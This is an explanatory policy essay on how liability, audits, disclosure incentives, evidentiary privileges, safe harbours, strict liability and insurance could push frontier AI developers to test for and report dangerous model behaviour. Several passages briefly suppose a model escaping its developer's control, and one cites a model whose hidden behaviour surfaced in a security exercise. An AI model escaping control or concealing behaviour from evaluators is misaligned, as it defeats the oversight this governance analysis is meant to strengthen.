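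A company that has promised a test in its framework now risks a fine for skipping it. In the earlier example, where testing and any repair cost $7 million on average, the company tested only if it had more than a 35% chance of paying for an undiscovered flaw. A certain fine of $1 million would lower that threshold to 30%, and a certain fine of $3 million would lower it to 20%. The company could avoid the fine by promising less, but it would have to publish the weaker framework and explain the change.

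The laws also cover only catastrophic risks, meaning that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or escaping control. The laws don't cover a false tip to the police or a program that gives kidney patients the wrong dose.

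Developers have to report the most serious incidents to the state. California allows 15 days from when the developer discovers the incident. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. In all three states the deadline depends on what the developer knows, so a company that doesn't look for incidents may have nothing to report. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, which gives developers less reason to avoid reporting, but the exemption does not by itself stop claimants from obtaining the reports in a lawsuit.

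California and Illinois also forbid developers from punishing safety staff who report a serious catastrophic danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. The list doesn't include independent evaluators, so these rules would not clearly protect an employee who took the same concern to one, such as METR.

Illinois goes further than the other two states by requiring an independent audit every year from 2028. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls this a significant step. The auditor must have access to everything it reasonably needs, and the developer may not make the auditor's payment depend on the result. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

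An audit makes it harder for a developer to skip a promised test and hide the fact. But the auditor only checks whether the developer obeyed the law and its own framework, and doesn't have to check whether the framework omits an important test. Ramakrishnan also worries that outside evaluators are too close to the companies, because they depend on the companies for access and many of their staff used to work there and may still own shares. Illinois partly addresses this by guaranteeing access and forbidding the developer and the auditing organisation from having a financial interest in each other. For individual staff, it only requires the report to list their conflicts. The developer also chooses its auditor and can choose a different one the next year.

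### Lower fines for companies that disclose

Under the audit policy of the EPA, the US environmental agency, a company that finds and discloses its own violation can avoid much of the fine. The agency generally divides a fine into one amount for the seriousness of the violation and another for what the company gained by not complying. It waives the first amount if the company found the violation through systematic auditing, disclosed it within 21 days, fixed it (usually within 60 days) and met several other conditions. If the company meets every condition except systematic auditing, the agency reduces the first amount by 75%. The agency can still collect the second amount.

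Suppose a company saved $2 million by leaving out a pollution control, and would face another $5 million for the seriousness of the violation. It would pay at most $2 million if it disclosed the violation, and $7 million if it stayed silent and got caught. Leaving aside the cost of the repair, disclosure is cheaper only if the chance of getting caught is above about 29%. Waiving the whole fine would encourage more disclosure, but companies could then profit from complying late.

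The agency has cited the large number of companies using the policy as evidence of success. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, examined about 3,400 violations that those companies disclosed from 1994 to 1999. Of these, 91.5% concerned reporting or record-keeping, compared with 17% of the violations found through ordinary enforcement. The telephone company GTE alone accounted for 511, all for failing to notify the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid. The fines before any reduction also suggested that self-reported violations were less serious.

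This may be partly because the policy excludes violations that caused serious harm or may have created an imminent and substantial danger. An AI version with the same exclusion would not cover the discoveries that matter most.

Toffel and Short (2007), in *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up*, found better results under the Clean Air Act. Facilities that disclosed violations improved their compliance. They also had fewer inspections afterwards, especially if their earlier records were good. A later version of the study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found improvement among firms that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves. Toffel and Short acknowledge that companies may hope disclosure will make inspectors more lenient, and leniency could explain part of an improved record.

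They also cite research suggesting that companies disclose mainly when they fear getting caught, though the evidence on inspections is mixed. None of the three state laws provides for inspectors to test developers' models, so an American state that copied the audit policy for AI would rely on a weaker threat of detection.

The EPA does not reduce penalties for violations that a company finds through monitoring the law already requires. A similar rule may be useful for AI developers. They would have to run the required tests anyway, and would earn a reduction only for problems they found through extra tests, which could include the exploratory tests that a developer worried about lawsuits might avoid.

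American aviation has had a confidential reporting programme since 1975. Pilots and other staff send reports to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing them. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly, but not for accidents or crimes. Toffel and Short note that in 2004 government auditors found no formal national evaluation of the programme's effectiveness.

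Keeping reports anonymous would also be harder in AI than in aviation. A report about an unnamed airliner could concern any of thousands of flights, but only a few companies train frontier models, so a description of what a model did might identify its developer. This problem would affect both the annual incident summaries that the state laws require and a confidential scheme.

### Keeping findings out of court

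Rules of evidence, unlike lower fines, can change what a company owes the people it injures. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a claimant can't use a repair made after an injury to prove that the company was negligent or its product defective. If the hospital's supplier ran its newer model on the dosing program after the accident and corrected the flaw, the patient couldn't use the correction to prove that the supplier had been careless.

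The rule still lets a claimant use the repair to show that a precaution was feasible, if the company disputes that. A developer that told the jury nobody could have used the unreleased model on dosing software might have to explain why its own staff did so a week after the injury. Federal courts have also often treated an investigation after an accident as outside the rule, even when they exclude the repair that followed, so a company gets less protection for looking for a flaw than for fixing it.

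A privilege for internal safety reviews would go further. Oregon created one for environmental audits in 1993, and 25 states had one by August 2001, according to a list in Pfaff and Sanchirico. These laws barred claimants from obtaining the confidential documents from a regular self-audit or using them in court. The EPA thought such laws protected too much and threatened to take back regulatory powers from states that adopted them.

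A similar privilege for AI developers would make a bad test result less damaging to the company and keep jurors from punishing it for comparing safety with cost. It might also take away a claimant's only proof. The hospital patient would lose relatively little, because an expert could run the dosing program and find the same flaw. Someone injured by a model that escaped from a developer's computers could lose much more, because the developer would have both the model and the records of what it did. A narrower privilege could cover the company's opinions and cost comparisons but not its test results and logs, though companies would then still have some reason to avoid testing.

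Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI, argues that courts define reasonable care too late and without enough expertise. By the time a jury decides whether a developer ran the right tests, the field may have changed so much that other companies can no longer use the verdict as a guide. Fathom wants experts to keep the standards up to date and companies to have a clear way to meet them. A safe harbour could give companies a reason to seek verification by reducing or removing liability for those that meet stated conditions. Fathom also wants injured people to still be able to take their case to court, which would limit how much protection a verified company could have.

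The effect of a safe harbour depends heavily on how much liability it blocks. In the earlier example of a repair that works three times out of four, liability for the remaining harm raised the average cost of testing from $7 million to $12 million, or to $22 million with tripled damages. A safe harbour against all liability would bring the cost back to $7 million but leave victims to bear $5 million of expected harm. If it blocked only punitive damages, the company would pay $12 million and victims would be fully compensated.

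A full safe harbour also gives companies little reason to run tests that the verifier doesn't require. An outside verifier might well have approved Mythos 5, because nobody had yet tried the security exercise that revealed its behaviour. The legislature could withhold protection from companies that knew of such a danger, but then companies would again benefit from not knowing. It could instead protect only companies that run open-ended searches for dangers, though a verifier would find those harder to check than a list of tests. Verifiers that compete for developers' business may also be tempted to require less testing.

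### Making it expensive not to look

Ramakrishnan suggests several penalties that legislatures might consider. A developer that loses a lawsuit over an injury would pay extra damages, to the claimant or the government, if it had not itself discovered and disclosed the harmful incident. It would also pay extra if it had not employed competent, independent outsiders to investigate such risks periodically. After a catastrophe, a company's officers and directors would be personally liable if it had employed no such outsiders. He also suggests penalizing a developer that omits a precaution a comparable developer takes.

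In the original testing example, doubling the damages for a company that hadn't investigated would lower the chance of liability needed to make testing worthwhile from 35% to 17.5%. But a court can double damages only if a claimant wins, so the company still expects to pay nothing if nobody can connect an injury to the model.

He offers two versions of the penalty for undiscovered incidents. In one, the developer pays extra whenever it failed to discover and disclose the incident. If a false tip like the one in Philadelphia led to a wrongful arrest, and the developer learned of it only when the lawsuit arrived, it would pay extra even if it had searched its logs carefully. In the other, it pays extra only if it did not take reasonable measures to find and disclose the incident. The second version is fairer, but the court would have to decide how much searching was reasonable, which is the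 same difficulty that constructive knowledge raises.

Extra damages also have no effect on a company that cannot pay the ordinary ones, such as the developer in the $200 billion example. Personal liability for officers and directors might still work, because losing their savings would matter to them even if those savings covered only a small share of the harm.

Ramakrishnan also warns that a developer that has caused a ruinous harm may wait years for a judgment and take large risks in the meantime to earn enough to survive. It could, for example, race to build a more powerful model. Heavier damages would probably leave more companies facing ruin and tempted to take such risks.

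He doubts that any of these penalties would be enough. He thinks the law must require developers to investigate and reduce risks, and that independent parties must have the power to check their work before anyone is hurt. In 2024 he argued that detailed regulation might be premature and that tort law was the better place to start. He changed his mind partly because highly dangerous capabilities had begun to emerge.

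### Strict liability for catastrophes

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, the model bill of July 2026, would make frontier developers pay for catastrophes however careful they were. It defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, at least 500 substantial injuries, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion of property damage. Developers who contributed to the same model would each be liable for the whole amount. A developer that released a model for anyone to download would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for the next five years. Businesses that only build on the model would be exempt, and developers could not use contracts to pass the liability to them.

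A court applying this rule would not have to decide what reasonable care was. The developer would decide which precautions, such as using an idle model for testing, cost less than the harm they prevented, and would pay if it decided wrongly. The bill leaves negligence claims in place, so the standard of care would still matter for punitive damages and for smaller harms like the hospital patient's injury, which would be far below the threshold.

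The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that proving negligence is an impossible burden when the evidence is inside the developers' labs. Weil makes the related point that when nobody can trace what caused a model's behavior, a claimant may struggle to show that a missing test would have prevented the injury. Ramakrishnan replies that courts have relaxed this kind of burden before. For example, when a company fails to warn people of a danger, some courts presume that the injured person would have followed a proper warning.

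He also thinks strict liability could give companies more reason to hide evidence. Suppose a developer's records are the only proof that its model caused $100 million of harm, and it has an even chance of persuading a jury that it took reasonable care. The records would cost it $50 million on average under negligence law but the full $100 million under strict liability, so strict liability would give it more reason not to create them.

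On the other hand, a company has more reason to prevent harm if it can't escape liability by proving it was careful. Which effect is larger depends on how easily victims can prove their claims. In the example where the repair works three times out of four, suppose the company's test records always let victims trace the remaining harm to it, but a court applying negligence law would not hold it liable for harm that reasonable care could not prevent. Testing then costs the company $12 million under strict liability and $7 million under negligence.

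If the company doesn't test its model, victims have to trace $20 million of expected harm to the model without the company's help. Under strict liability, the company will test if victims have more than a 60% chance of tracing the harm. Under negligence, victims must also prove carelessness. If they have a 70% chance of proving it, the company will test once the chance of tracing the harm exceeds 50%, so negligence gives the better incentive. If they have only a 50% chance of proving it, the chance of tracing the harm must exceed 70%, so strict liability is better. The institute's case is therefore strongest where victims can identify the model but cannot find out what its developer did wrong.

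Lawsuits can reveal how a company handled risk, because claimants who have to prove carelessness look for evidence of internal arguments, ignored warnings and shortened tests, as the lawyers in *Raine* have done. Under strict liability they would need less of this evidence, but Ramakrishnan expects them to keep looking for it because it can increase punitive damages.

The model bill's thresholds could give developers another reason not to investigate. The bill adds up deaths over 12 months, even from separate incidents. A developer that knew of 98 deaths linked to its models would have a strong financial reason not to find out whether two more suicides were also linked. Requiring developers to investigate and report deaths would help, but the bill doesn't do so.

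### When insurers would reward care

Insurers could give developers a reason to test by charging careful companies less. Suppose a $1 million test prevents $3 million of expected claims. If the insurer can check that the company ran the test properly, it can lower the premium by up to $3 million, which would more than cover the cost of the test. If it can't check, it has to charge the same whether or not the company tests. An insured company then has less reason to test than an uninsured one, because the insurer pays for the harm.

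The insurer must also expect to pay for a large share of the harm. In the $200 billion example, moving from the basic to the advanced safety regime cost $40 million and cut the risk by half a percentage point. An insurer whose policy paid at most $1 billion would save only $5 million on average, so it could not afford a discount large enough to cover the $40 million.

Insurance is therefore more likely to reward developers for guarding against frequent, moderate injuries, such as those from wrong doses, because claims are traceable and insurers can learn from experience. Even for these injuries, an insurer would need staff or auditors who could judge whether a test was any good. The model bill does not require developers to buy insurance, and the institute expects some failures to be too large for any insurer to cover.

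### Using several rules together

| Design | Effect on testing | Effect on disclosure | Compensation for victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published frameworks and incident reports | Small increase, mainly in promised tests | More about catastrophic risks | No new claim, but existing claims remain |
| Independent audits | Promised tests are harder to skip | Redacted audit reports become public | No new claim |
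| Lower fines for disclosure | More if companies fear getting caught | More, perhaps mostly of minor faults | Unchanged |
| Privilege for internal reviews | Probably more | Less for claimants | Harder to obtain |
| Full safe harbour | More required tests, perhaps fewer others | Depends on the conditions | Lost for protected harms |
| Extra damages for not looking | More if victims can win | More incident reports | Higher if claimants receive the extra damages |
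| Strict liability | More if victims can trace the harm | More reason to hide causes | Easier to win, up to what the company can pay |
| Insurance | More if insurers can check | More to insurers | More money to pay claims |

Some of these rules would work better together. A legislature could protect companies that test, disclose and repair from punitive damages, and double the damages for companies that don't test. In the example of the repair that works three times out of four, a company that tested would then expect to pay at most $12 million. A company that didn't test would expect to pay its chance of liability multiplied by $40 million, so it would test if that chance was above 30%. In the earlier version with tripled damages, the company wouldn't test however high its chance of liability was.

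Even this combination would do little about harms that victims could almost never trace to a model. For those harms, the law would have to require the test itself, and someone would have to check that the company had run it.
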